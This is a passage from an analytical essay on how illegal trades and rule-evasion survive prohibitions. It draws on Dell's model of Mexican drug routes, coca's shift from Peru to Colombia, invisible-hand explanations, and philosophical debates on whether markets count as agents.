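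The second half of the study asks where the drugs went. Dell turned the Mexican road network into a graph, a set of points joined by lines of known length. Drugs start in the municipalities that produce marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine, and end at a border crossing or a port. In the simplest version, each producing municipality has one trafficker, who takes the shortest route:

cost of a route = total length of its roads, or infinity if it enters a municipality with a narrowly elected PAN mayor

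Each time such a mayor takes office, the model closes that municipality and recalculates every route. Dell could then check the new routes against monthly records of drug seizures, which the model had not used to calculate them.

For example, a trafficker might have two highways from a farm to the border, a western one of 800 km and an eastern one of 850 km. The trafficker takes the western one. Then the last town on it elects a PAN mayor, and avoiding the town by back roads adds 120 km. The western trip is now 920 km, so the trafficker takes the eastern highway from the start. Drugs then turn up in eastern towns that may be hundreds of kilometres from the town that held the election.

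Seizures followed the model's predictions. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that the authorities would seize locally produced drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of seizures rose by about 18%. The results hardly changed when Dell left out municipalities next to the ones with new PAN mayors. Cocaine seizures showed no such increase. Cocaine enters Mexico elsewhere and mostly travels by other roads, so the police had probably not just become more active. Dell also reran the analysis 1,000 times with invented election results, and the estimate from the real results was more than three standard deviations above the average from the invented ones. With elections up to 2010 included, however, the relationship between new routes and the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

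A rival model, in which crackdowns push drugs into neighbouring municipalities, did worse, and its predictions had no statistically significant link with seizures. Dell modelled whole routes on the assumption that a single trafficker makes one "global" decision about the journey. If each trafficker instead sold to the best contact in the next municipality, and that contact did the same, economists' usual models of local dealings would be appropriate.

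On this reading, the drugs' jump to distant roads is the third sign of planning, but a chain of local dealers could make the same jump if price changes passed from one dealer to the next. Suppose a load is worth $2,000 at the border and costs $1 per kilometre to move. Before the election, a buyer on the western highway can offer the farm $1,200 and a buyer on the eastern highway $1,150. When the last western town closes, dealers near it pay less, so those behind them pay less too, until the western offer at the farm drops to $1,080. The farmer then sells to the eastern buyer, and the load takes the shortest open route although nobody in the chain has looked at a map. The method Dell used to compute routes relies on the same fact, that the best route from any point depends only on the next step and the best route from there. Everyone in such a chain still thinks about which offer to take,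 but none of them has to know about the election.

Seizure data also can't separate switching from selection, because the police recorded only what they found, where and when. Eastern seizures would rise if western groups had changed highways, but also if western groups had collapsed and eastern groups had expanded on their existing route to serve the same buyers. The Price equation can't divide the change between switching and selection here, because Dell's data follow municipalities, not trafficking groups. A partial test would be to look at the weeks between an election and the new mayor's first day. Dell's model treats a municipality as closed only once the mayor takes office, but a trafficker who reads the newspapers could leave earlier, while one who reacts only to arrests could not.

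### How coca moved from Peru to Colombia

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought coca paste there and flew it home in small planes to make cocaine. From the late 1980s until 2001, and most intensively from 1995, the United States helped the region's air forces find those planes and force or shoot them down. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, gives US estimates of what happened to the coca fields.

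| Year | Coca in Peru (hectares) | Coca in Colombia (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

Over five years, coca cultivation fell by 81,200 hectares in Peru and rose by 85,300 in Colombia. Critics of drug policy call this the balloon effect, because air squeezed out of one part of a balloon moves to another. Friesendorf thinks the comparison misleads because the coca trade moved for many reasons and not, like air in a balloon, for just one. Comparing money with water misleads for much the same reason.

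A fungus appeared in Peru's main growing area in 1991 and destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca there. The Peruvian economy improved, which made coffee more attractive. In Colombia, guerrillas and paramilitaries grew stronger and protected or taxed the crop. Any of these might have shifted some coca growing from Peru to Colombia even without patrols.

Prices help to distinguish between the causes. A fungus makes coca scarce, which should raise its price. But in the Upper Huallaga Valley, the price of a kilo of leaves fell from $3 to $0.40 between January and September 1995, and that of a kilo of paste from $850 to $100. Buyers had evidently stopped coming. Friesendorf attributes this to the air campaign and to the arrest that year of the leaders of the Cali group, then Colombia's largest trafficking organisation. He concludes that coca might have moved without the campaign, but more slowly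 and less completely.

Whether these events look like replacement or switching depends on which participants one follows. Among farmers it was largely replacement. Peruvian growers lost their buyers, and Colombian peasants, whom traffickers paid or threatened, planted coca instead. A large trafficking group that began to buy coca in Colombia had switched suppliers. But many of the groups that bought Colombian coca were small successors to the Cali organisation, with no planes and no contacts abroad. Friesendorf stresses that they bought local coca out of necessity, not as a strategy. Arrests had removed the groups with planes, so groups without them made up a growing share of the trade. This selection raised demand for Colombian coca even where no surviving group had changed its habits.

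Smuggling pilots in Peru probably switched more than they were replaced. In late November 1995 Peru suspended its shootdown policy for over a month, and smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply. Pilots who had stayed home could return during the suspension, unlike those who had been shot down or jailed. Pilots' fees rose from about $30,000 a load in 1994 to about $180,000 in 1997, as one would expect if pilots were weighing the danger.

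The Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the US military, estimated that from March to November 1995 the Peruvians intercepted 13% of flights and deterred another 64%. By that estimate, they deterred about five times as many flights as they intercepted. The institute also calculated that a pilot with an 88% chance of getting through on each trip has only a 46% chance of surviving six trips (0.88⁶). Friesendorf warns that scholars have harshly criticized the institute's work on drugs, and that nobody knew the total number of flights. At a congressional hearing in 1994, estimates of the number of planes shot down over Peru ranged from 0 to 31.

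Some traffickers may also have planned ahead. Colombian trafficker Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha may have grown coca in his own country in the late 1980s in case supplies from Peru and Bolivia were cut off. Colombian planting had also been rising since at least 1992, three years before the air campaign reached full strength. The Institute for Defense Analyses thought traffickers might have expected the air route to become riskier, or might have been responding to the higher fees pilots charged after earlier operations. The hectare figures fit both explanations, as well as an expansion by groups that had always grown coca in Colombia.

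### Cocaine after Medellín and Cali

Replacement is easiest to establish when the old traders are known to be dead or in prison. Security forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín group, in December 1993. The rival Cali group had overtaken Medellín by then, and hundreds of small organisations replaced Cali after the arrests of 1995. Friesendorf reports that cocaine's use, price, purity and availability in the United States stayed fairly stable through the second half of the 1990s. According to Kenney's figures, Colombian output had been rising throughout.

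After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán in 1989, the Medellín group had to keep a low profile, and smuggling flights out of Peru may have fallen from five or six a day to six a week. By the middle of 1992 there were an estimated 20 a day. So the trade depended on particular people for a while, until others, above all the Cali group, more than made up the loss.

Some buyers in Peru and Bolivia were replaced too. As Colombians stayed away, local people began to make the finished drug. Cocaine rose from 9% of the coca products that authorities seized in Bolivia in 1994 to 61% a year later. Colombian traffickers had taught some Peruvians how to run the laboratories because it was safer to let them do it. A count of who left and who entered would show this as replacement, even though the incumbents had decided to hand part of the business to the newcomers.

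Felbab-Brown argues in *Drugs and drones* that police pressure tends to remove the least competent traffickers and leave the toughest and most adaptable. If that is right, this selection makes planning more common even if nobody has learnt anything, and anyone who interviews the survivors will hear about foresight. The stable supply of the 1990s can't confirm this, because supply could have been just as stable if the newcomers had been no cleverer than the people they replaced.

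### Goods that go through a third country

Trade under sanctions often leaves better records than the drug trade does, because the goods are legal until someone sends them to a prohibited destination. But national trade totals, like hectares of coca, don't show whether the same people carried on or others replaced them. Suppose country A stops selling machine parts to country B, and its sales to country C rise by the same amount as C's sales to B. The parts are probably reaching B through C. A's old exporters may have found a middleman in C, or they may have obeyed the sanctions and lost the business to new companies. Traders in C who had always supplied B may also have expanded.

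Researchers could tell these cases apart using customs records that name each company and give its founding date. But the records could still mislead them, because an exporter who wants to hide can register a new company in C and sell through it. A researcher who counts companies will see an old firm leave and a new one enter, and will attribute the change to selection, even though the same person has switched and deliberately concealed it. Researchers therefore need to track owners, but sanctions give owners a reason to stay out of the records.

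### Prohibitions that held

Rules that work attract less attention than rules that fail. Felbab-Brown cites two that worked: anti-theft devices radically reduced car theft, and safe rooms aboard ships, together with heavy naval patrols, radically reduced piracy off Somalia. The thieves and pirates probably still wanted money, so intending to get round an obstacle is evidently not enough to succeed.

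One reason is that the nearest substitute may be blocked as well. Dell cites a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of Buenos Aires, where police guarded Jewish institutions. Car theft fell sharply nearby, but some of it may have moved as little as two blocks away, where cars were just as easy to steal. When most cars in a city have a device that stops thieves from driving them off, a thief who moves two blocks faces the same obstacle.

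Felbab-Brown contrasts these successes with drug trafficking and other "transactional" crimes, in which the customer wants the deal to happen. When police seize cocaine, whatever gets through can sell for a higher price, which pays for the next attempt. The remaining flights became more dangerous, for example, but the sixfold rise in pilots' fees made them much better paid. A shortage of stolen cars raises prices less, because few people will pay more for a stolen car than for a legal one. Car owners also resist theft, while cocaine users help dealers avoid the police.

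Whether a prohibition appears to have worked can also depend on how widely one counts. Bolivia roughly halved its coca cultivation between 1998 and 2001 with an aggressive eradication campaign, but according to researchers quoted by Friesendorf, the total across the Andes stayed at about 200,000 hectares a year from 1992 to 2002. The fall in car theft might similarly conceal a rise in burglary. Ruling that out would require data on what the thieves did next, as well as on car thefts.

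## How separate intentions add up to a result nobody planned

A trafficker who builds a new boat and a pilot who asks for a higher fee both know what they want. The aggregated-intention account holds that circumvention consists of decisions like theirs. The account still has to explain how thousands of such decisions fit together well enough to keep a trade going when most of the people making them have never met.

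### Human action without human design

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design" (quoted in Tieffenbach, 2013, *Invisible-hand explanations*). The economist Friedrich Hayek later used a version of the phrase as an essay title.

In an article also called *Invisible-hand explanations*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1978) divided explanations of such institutions into two kinds. An aggregate explanation starts from individuals with their own aims and traces how their actions add up to the pattern. A functional-evolutionary explanation starts from existing practices and describes how a process like natural selection keeps the ones that serve society best.

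Aggregate explanations correspond to the aggregated-intention account of circumvention. Functional-evolutionary explanations correspond only roughly to the selection-based account, because a smuggling route can survive by being profitable to its users without doing society any good. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argues that conservatives who appeal to the invisible hand against social planners have failed to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. If a practice grew out of many separate choices, then nobody designed it, but it hasn't necessarily passed any test of usefulness.

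Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, would drop functional-evolutionary explanations altogether. He points out that people can often tell that an arrangement would fail without trying it, so selection has fewer failures to remove. And if a practice does survive because it is useful, either somebody arranged for it to survive or its survival resulted from people pursuing their own aims, which an aggregate explanation covers. This is a good argument against explaining customs by their benefit to society. It is weaker against Alchian's argument about firms, in which an industry changes although no manager responds to anything.

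The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a standard example of aggregation. In the version Curren describes, 35 white and 35 black people live in random order in a row of 70 houses. Each person's neighbourhood is their own house and the four houses on each side. People want only that their own colour not be in the minority there, and anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this wish. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the row has turned into six segregated clusters.

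Nobody in the model wants segregation. If the colours alternated along the whole row, every resident would have their own colour in five of the nine nearby houses and no reason to move. Clusters form because each move also changes the neighbourhood for the people left behind and for those near the new address.

Ullmann-Margalit thought that the stages of such a story, told in order, were the mechanism. Curren objects that a list of stages doesn't explain why one leads to the next. The residents' wishes explain that, if we assume the residents act sensibly on them. In Catalonia, too, a timeline of the cap, the expired leases and the new seasonal contracts would not explain the shift without the landlords' interest in a higher rent.

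### How much the participants may know

Ullmann-Margalit's definition of an aggregate explanation requires that the participants "neither foresee this resultant of their actions nor intend to bring it about". Schelling's residents meet this condition, but many evaders don't. A company that manages seasonal lets may expect the whole sector to grow and hope that it does. Traffickers presumably know that cocaine will keep reaching the United States whatever happens to them. Taken literally, the definition would rule out an invisible-hand explanation if even one participant foresaw the result.

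According to Tieffenbach, the philosopher Leo Zaibert has complained that such a condition limits these explanations to societies of fools, because the link between what people do separately and what results is often obvious.

Curren proposes a repair in a footnote. In a competitive market, someone might correctly foresee that the price of beets will rise to a certain level, and someone else might even try to push it there. Neither affects the explanation, because neither has enough power to move the price. It is therefore enough to require that no single person or collective foresees the result, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so, since anyone who met all three conditions would be a planner.

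Whether a case of circumvention passes this test depends on which result we want to explain. For a smuggling market, the result might be that drugs keep arriving after a crackdown. Many traffickers foresee this, and all of them work on their own part of it, but none can ensure it. At their height, the leading Colombian organisations each supplied only about 6% of American and European cocaine on average.

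If a cartel's members control most of the supply, the cartel has power, effort and foresight, so the high price is by design. But the high price may also lead outsiders to start producing the same goods, which the cartel doesn't intend.

KPMG, which promoted the tax shelter BLIPS, comes close to being the planner of the losses its clients claimed through it. KPMG foresaw those claims, worked hard to bring them about, and had much of the power to do so, although it needed a bank to lend the money and clients to sign. A tax inspector who saw the returns one at a time might have taken them for unrelated bad investments. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, uses the term "hidden-hand explanation" for one that shows apparently unrelated events to be the result of a design. But KPMG wasn't the planner of the spread of such shelters through the accounting industry, since competitors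 sold their own.

Power comes in degrees, and Curren doesn't say how much of it makes someone a designer. Nozick raises a harder case, in which people set up an institution whose incentives will lead others to produce a certain pattern. The pattern is invisible to the people inside the institution "but not to its designers". If legislators had left seasonal leases out of a rent cap so that owners could escape it, they would have planned the escape even if every landlord thought only of one flat. The known facts don't show that anyone did this in Catalonia.

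### How a price coordinates strangers

In *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, Hull (1997) considers the most important issue to be what kind of mechanism is supposed to produce the result. Schelling's residents can see who lives next door, but smugglers hide from the police, and therefore largely from one another, so their actions must fit together in some other way.

Hayek described such a result in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose one of the world's sources of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and people who use tin use less of it or turn to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. They don't need to know why tin is scarce, and would do the same if somebody had found a profitable new use for it. Perhaps only a handful of people know the cause, yet tens of thousands adjust to it without anyone giving an order.

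A ban can set off the same process. Suppose a carrier spends $100 on each load and wants at least $20 for the work. While the trade is legal every load arrives, and competition keeps the price near $120. Then the government bans the trade, seizes half of the loads and fines the carrier $200 for each one it catches. Buyers pay only for loads that arrive, so a carrier now breaks even when

chance of arrival × price = $120 + chance of seizure × $200

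When both chances are one half, the price has to be $440. Carriers lose money at the old price of $120, so they stop. Loads become scarce, and the buyers who want them most offer more, until the price reaches $440 and carriers are willing to start again.

Now suppose a stranger with a fishing boat learns the price of a load. She knows another route on which 80% of loads would get through. At $440 a load, she would make an average of $212 after costs and fines, while carriers on the old route make $20. She starts carrying loads, and so do other people with boats. The extra supply pushes the price down. They can keep carrying loads until the price reaches $200, where 80% of it covers their costs, their expected fines and the $20 they make. Carriers on the old route still need $440, so they leave long before then. The trade has moved to the new route, and she did not need to know who used the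 old one or why they stopped.

Profits created by the ban have also funded the search for ways to defeat it. As long as the price stays at $440, anyone who finds the better route earns $192 a load more than an ordinary carrier and can spend some of that on experiments. Mermelstein's group could afford its trials because one successful shipment was worth so much.

The process depends on how much buyers will pay. If nobody will pay more than $300 for a load, carriers on the old route can't continue, and only people with a route that gets at least 64% of loads through can replace them. If nobody knows of such a route, the ban works.

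A rent cap holds down the price that would otherwise have risen, so the signal for Catalan landlords was instead the gap between the two kinds of rent, which they could see in any set of advertisements.

The woman with the boat has to know about the ban, or she wouldn't hide the cargo. A mechanic who repairs her engine, or a farmer who plants more because the price of leaves has gone up, may not know or care. Both help the trade survive without evading anything.

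Curren gives an example in which such people contribute much to the result. He wrote in 1987 that American gun shops could legally sell only registered handguns, and that criminals strongly preferred guns that were not registered in their own names. Yet many murders involved guns that the police could not trace to the killer through registration. Curren attributes this to people who buy guns for protection and hide them badly at home, and to others who steal them, usually in burglaries. The violence that follows frightens more people into buying guns, which gives burglars more to steal. Police investigators in New Orleans told Curren that nine out of ten handguns involved in crimes were in the hands of someone other than the lawful owner.

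The frightened householders obeyed the registration rule and would have hated the result. The burglars wanted something to sell and may never have thought about registration. Only the people who used the guns clearly wanted what the rule was meant to prevent. Curren compares this arrangement to an engine, in which each part uses another part's output, whereas in Schelling's street everybody does the same thing. So the aggregated-intention account has to include people whose purposes have nothing to do with the rule, as well as those who deliberately evade it.

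### Acting in parallel and acting together

Curren's test allows for a collective planner but includes no criterion for when people count as a collective. The world's smugglers together have the power to keep smuggling going, and some of them supply the effort and foresight. If they counted as one collective, every smuggling market would have a planner.

In 1990, the philosopher John Searle gave an example that helps to settle this. Two groups of business graduates have learnt Adam Smith's theory that the best way to help humanity is to pursue one's own selfish interests. In one group, each graduate decides separately to do so and knows that the others have decided the same. In the other, the graduates make a pact on graduation day to help humanity together by each pursuing their own interests. The two groups may then behave identically. Searle holds that only the graduates with the pact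 are acting together, because a shared intention is more than a set of matching individual ones, even when everybody knows that they match.

Tieffenbach uses this example to change what counts as an invisible-hand explanation. On her account, the participants may foresee the result and even aim at it, as long as each thinks of it as something "I" am doing, not something "we" are doing. Only the graduates without a pact would then produce an invisible-hand result, even though they intend it.

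One of Tieffenbach's arguments comes from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. Drivers keep to the right because each expects the others to, and each wants to do whatever the others do. They see the pattern and want it, but they need no legislator or agreement to maintain it. If an invisible-hand result must be unintended, this case is excluded, although nobody designed it.

People can base their choices on what the others do without acting together. In a story by the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, Bill and Susan hate each other, and each goes to the theatre only because the other is going and will have a worse evening as a result. Both know all this. Each intends that they both be there, but neither would say "we are going to the theatre".

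Rival tax advisers can also have intentions that depend on one another without having an intention in common. For example, each firm might leave its shelters unregistered because its competitors do.

It may be hard to tell whether people think "I" or "we", but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on joint commitment, which Tieffenbach discusses, suggests looking at what they owe one another. People who have committed themselves together owe it to one another to do their part, and the others are entitled to rebuke anyone who doesn't. A cartel member who secretly cuts prices has let the other members down, whereas an accounting firm that registered its shelters would have annoyed its competitors without breaking any promise to them. One member's cheating doesn't dissolve the cartel, because, as the philosopher Hans-Bernard Schmid argues, people can be acting together even when some of them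 are forgetful or unwilling to do their share.

Most circumvention needs no pact. As Lewis explains, people mainly need promises when they would all benefit if everyone did something, but each would do better by not doing it, as when everyone is asked to save water in a drought. Price-fixing is like this, since each member of a cartel gains by undercutting the rest. But a landlord gains from seasonal leases whether or not other landlords use them, so landlords don't need promises from each other.

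The Scottish writer John Millar reasoned in the same way about the end of slavery. In the retelling in Tieffenbach's doctoral thesis, *Invisible-hand Explanations* (2011), conquests brought in slaves who had to live far from their owner's house, where nobody could watch them closely. They worked less, and coercion became more expensive, until paying them was cheaper. Every owner then had a reason to pay for labour, whatever other owners did, so the owners didn't need to agree on anything. Tieffenbach notes that governments later ended slavery by law, which Millar, writing in 1771, could not know, so showing that a result could have come about without a planner doesn't show that it did.

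### Why the pattern comes back

The account so far explains how a trade can move to a new route, but not why the trade survives when the people on that route go to prison.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes between explaining how a pattern arose, what keeps it going from day to day, and why it is resilient, meaning that it would survive a disturbance. Suppose a ball is rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts don't explain why it started rolling or why it is rolling straight now. But they do explain why we can rely on it to keep to its line, because they would send it back if a gust of wind pushed it sideways.

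Pettit wants to defend economists who explain behaviour by self-interest even where people seem to act out of habit, friendship or duty. He suggests that self-interest often works like the posts. People follow custom until a serious threat to their interests sets off "alarm bells", and then they start to calculate. Golf clubs, for example, may have spread because people enjoy hitting a ball. If fees rose sharply, members thinking of leaving would notice how many business contacts they made there, and many would stay. The contacts would then explain why golf clubs are hard to get rid of, even if nobody founded a club to make them.

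Biologists and economists explain stable equilibria in the same way. In many species about half of the young are male. R. A. Fisher's explanation was that if one sex became rarer, parents who produced more of it would have more grandchildren, and the numbers would even out again. This doesn't explain how the ratio first came about.

The people working in an illegal trade constantly calculate their own interests, but the trade can also draw on people who haven't joined it yet. A pilot who flies tourists today, but would fly cocaine for three times the current fee, plays no part in the trade while other pilots do the job for less. If those pilots go to prison and the fee triples, he helps to bring the trade back. So the people who invent a smuggling method can be entirely different from the people who keep the trade going.

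Pettit adds that once we know what makes a pattern resilient, we may reasonably guess that the same thing preserved it in the past. Police often disrupt drug markets, so the reserve has had many chances to take effect. American cocaine supply stayed fairly stable after the Medellín and Cali groups fell.

Ullmann-Margalit believed that a good story of how a pattern could have arisen also helps us see why it lasts, even if the story is false. Curren thinks this expects too much from a story about origins. To explain why a pattern lasts, we have to list the roles people play in it, find out what they gain from them, and show that enough people will want to play them.

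Suppose a trade needs 50 pilots and 5,000 people in the region can fly. At the present fee, 2% of them, or 100, are willing to smuggle. If police jail 40 of the willing pilots, 60 remain and nothing much changes. If police jail 80, only 20 remain, and the fee has to rise until 30 of the other 4,900, or about 0.6%, agree to smuggle. Whether the trade recovers depends on whether buyers will pay that higher fee, which we can't learn from a history of how the first pilot started smuggling.

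Curren also considers people outside the pattern who could stop it but don't. He thinks a law could easily break the cycle of gun purchases and thefts, so a fuller explanation might have to cover lobbying and campaign donations. Similarly, seasonal leases in Catalonia remained a way around the cap until the regional parliament acted. In Curren's view, explaining why outsiders didn't intervene can add to an explanation based on the participants' motives but can't replace it.

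The ban itself may be resilient too. Pettit sketches how harsh criminal penalties could persist in this way. Suppose a government lowers the penalties for some type of crime and overall crime falls as a result. Sooner or later someone will still commit an outrageous crime of that type. Newspapers report it, the public is furious, and politicians who want to be re-elected promise tougher sentences. If drug laws work like this, a ban and the trade that evades it can persist side by side for decades, each returning whenever something disturbs it.

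### New people with the same motives, and with different ones

If strangers can replace the people who go to prison, we may not need to know much about any particular person. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued for something like this in a 1994 article, *Rational Choice and Social Theory*. According to Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they think that theories of rational choice work best where competition and scarcity leave people few options. Economists don't need to examine what a firm's managers believe or desire to predict that it will maximise profit in a competitive market. The managers may love money, love the product or fear their shareholders, but the firm behaves in much the same way. The interests that explain its behaviour come from its position in the market, so the prediction still holds if one manager replaces another.

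Satz and Ferejohn's claim is about what an explanation has to mention. It doesn't imply that managers have no thoughts or that thoughts have no effects, and they reject the more radical view that mental states are only labels for behaviour. They also don't apply the claim everywhere, because they think the behaviour of political parties is much more predictable than that of individual voters. Sunder draws a similar distinction from computer simulations, in which some market outcomes are robust and others depend on how intelligent the traders are.

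Replacing people is therefore a fair test of how much a pattern depends on psychology, but what it shows depends on who the replacements are. If police arrest one set of pilots and others with the same desire for money and tolerance for risk take over, the trade continues. This shows that the trade didn't need those particular pilots, but it might still stop if the new pilots wanted something else.

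Imagine instead that 99% of the 5,000 people who can fly would never smuggle at any price. The trade still has the 50 pilots it needs. Landlords are different, because each has only so many flats. If 30 out of 100 landlords, with one flat each, refuse on principle to use seasonal leases, those 30 flats stay on ordinary leases, because the other landlords can't let them. An evasion can survive widespread honesty if a few willing people can supply the whole market. Tax shelters are an extreme case, because a few designers can serve every client.

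The same reasoning doesn't apply to customers, because a few willing buyers can't buy for everyone else. If nearly all rich people had paid their taxes willingly, KPMG would have had hardly anyone to sell to, however many clever designers it hired.

Competition can also determine which motives last. A landlord who owns a flat outright can be generous and accept the capped rent for years without going out of business, so knowing the rule and the rents is not enough to predict what that landlord will do. A firm that sells tax shelters has less freedom to act on such motives. If KPMG's memo on registration was right about the competition, managers who insisted on registering shelters would have lost business to managers who didn't. In Satz and Ferejohn's view, the environment in such cases selects for people whose psychology fits its constraints. Anyone who interviewed the remaining managers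 would find that they all thought alike, and might wrongly conclude that tax advisers are naturally like that.

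## Whether the market itself is an agent

If the people in a trade are interchangeable, one could argue that the trade itself gets round the rule and that people only carry out its moves. On that view, the market is the agent behind the circumvention.

Whether a market could be an agent depends on the definition of agency. On the standard view in philosophy, agents act intentionally, and their mental states cause what they do. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, beings that can't act intentionally also seem capable of genuine agency. Looser definitions are therefore possible, and markets meet some of them.

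Consider again the smuggling market that moves to a safer route after a ban, although nobody planned the move.

### Firms, cartels and open markets

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises three conditions for agency set by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must have states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and states that motivate it, such as desires, and it must be able to process both and act on them. List and Pettit hold that anything that meets these conditions is an agent, whatever it is made of, so companies, trade unions, governments and churches can qualify.

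A group's beliefs can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three partners in a smuggling firm agree to change routes only if the patrols are permanent and their new boat is reliable.

| Partner | Are the patrols permanent? | Is the boat reliable? | Change routes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

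The partners reject the plan by two to one if they vote on it directly. But if they vote on the two questions and accept what the answers imply, the firm changes routes, even though only the first partner holds both of the beliefs that support the change. List and Pettit use votes like this to argue that a group's attitudes are not just the sum of its members' attitudes. A firm that decides by voting on the questions has a view of its own, which it can record and apply to its next decision.

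A cartel can also qualify as an agent if it has a procedure for forming a view and acting on it. The Cali group seems to have had one, since it had a special unit for studying failures.

In an open market, the price is the best candidate for something the market believes. A price of $440 a load reflects the danger of the old route, although no carrier may have calculated that danger. But the same price could also reflect expensive fuel or eager buyers, and nothing in the market distinguishes these causes. The market also has no procedure for using the price and a goal to decide what to do. Each carrier does that for one boat. List and Pettit themselves treat talk of what "the market" demands as metaphorical shorthand for a pattern in what many people believe and do.

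Pettit's more recent list of the elements of group agency includes a voice that the members authorise and a capacity to make commitments. A government could in principle negotiate a truce with a cartel, but not with the smuggling market, because nobody is authorised to make commitments on the market's behalf.

Some markets have organisers, and *Markets as dualistic, semi-decentralized organizations* separates their work from the trading itself. The company that runs a stock exchange is one such organiser, and it may well be a group agent. But it decides the rules of trading, not which shares people buy, so its agency does not explain where the money goes.

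### Whether a market wants anything

Economists often infer what someone wants from the trades they accept. If a person's choices are inconsistent enough, a trader can lead them through a series of swaps that leaves them with less than they started with. Markets are hard to exploit in this way, which might suggest that a market has consistent preferences.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks a market does not act like a single agent, and he argued the point with Nate Soares, another researcher in the field. Soares wrote up their exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In one example, the market consists of only Alice and Bob, and an outsider makes two offers. Under the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Under the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms, so Bob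 refuses. A single owner of both stocks would have accepted both offers and ended up with two more peppers and the same number of mushrooms. The market passed up that gain, which an agent with consistent wants wouldn't do. Wentworth concluded that groups of agents do not in general act like an agent.

Soares replied that Alice and Bob could accept both offers, after which Alice could give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Clever enough traders would look for such side deals, and the group would stop passing up free gains. Wentworth partly agreed, but said that real financial markets consist of poorly coordinated people who may not find these deals.

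Wentworth's description fits the smuggling market better because smugglers hide from one another and can't sue a partner for keeping the extra pepper. If they made side deals whenever it paid, they would have built most of a cartel, with a way to make joint decisions and divide the proceeds. So Soares's argument shows how a market might become an agent, not that an ordinary market already is one.

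### Predicting a market as if it had a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a thing works inside. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour on that basis. Dennett sets out the procedure in a chapter that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* goes through in detail. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. According to Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything whose behaviour can be predicted and explained this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

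At first, the intentional stance predicts the smuggling market well. If the market wants to deliver its goods and believes that the patrols are on the old route, it should look for another route, and it does. But this prediction is very vague, and the stance is worse at predicting numbers.

Suppose a harbour has 100 boats, each of which can either fish or smuggle on the new route. Fishing earns a boat $20 a day. Smuggling earns $100 minus $1 for every boat on the route, because crowds attract patrols. If each boat has its own owner, boats keep joining the route until smuggling pays no better than fishing, at 80 boats. Every boat then earns $20, and the harbour earns $2,000. A single owner of all 100 boats would send only 40 to smuggle, which would earn $60 each while the other 60 fished, for a total of $3,600.

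Someone who treated the harbour as a single profit-seeking agent would therefore predict 40 boats but would find 80. They would predict the correct number if they treated each owner as an agent.

With enough freedom to choose the goal afterwards, we can attribute a desire to almost anything that behaves regularly. For example, someone who believes the market has a mind could propose a different goal for the harbour: the sum of what a trip paid when each smuggling boat joined the route, plus $20 for every boat still fishing. This total is highest at 80 smuggling boats, so the harbour behaves exactly as if it wanted to maximize it. But nobody receives that sum or has any reason to care about it.

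In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to limit when we can attribute beliefs and desires to something. He thinks the attribution must unify behavior that would otherwise look unrelated. A hungry animal finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and only those, but saying that the animal wants food brings them together. A thermostat closes its switch when the room is cold, and one simple mechanism already covers everything it does, so saying that it wants the room to be warmer doesn't unify anything further.

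After a ban, routes change, fees rise, and small organisations replace large ones. The carriers' wish to earn money and stay out of prison explains much of this, so attributing a separate desire to the market would add very little to the explanation.

### Whether the market would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

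Kenton and colleagues turn this into a series of experiments, which they illustrate with a mouse on ice. The mouse can go left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it should start going left.

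Another experiment separates the mouse's ends from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that reaching a particular square was only a means. The cheese is an end, because the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is even when getting it leads to nothing else.

The same approach works on the harbour. Suppose new patrols cut the earnings from every smuggling trip by $20. The number of smuggling boats falls from 80 to 60 if they have separate owners, and from 40 to 30 if they have a single owner. Both harbours have adapted, so both look like agents.

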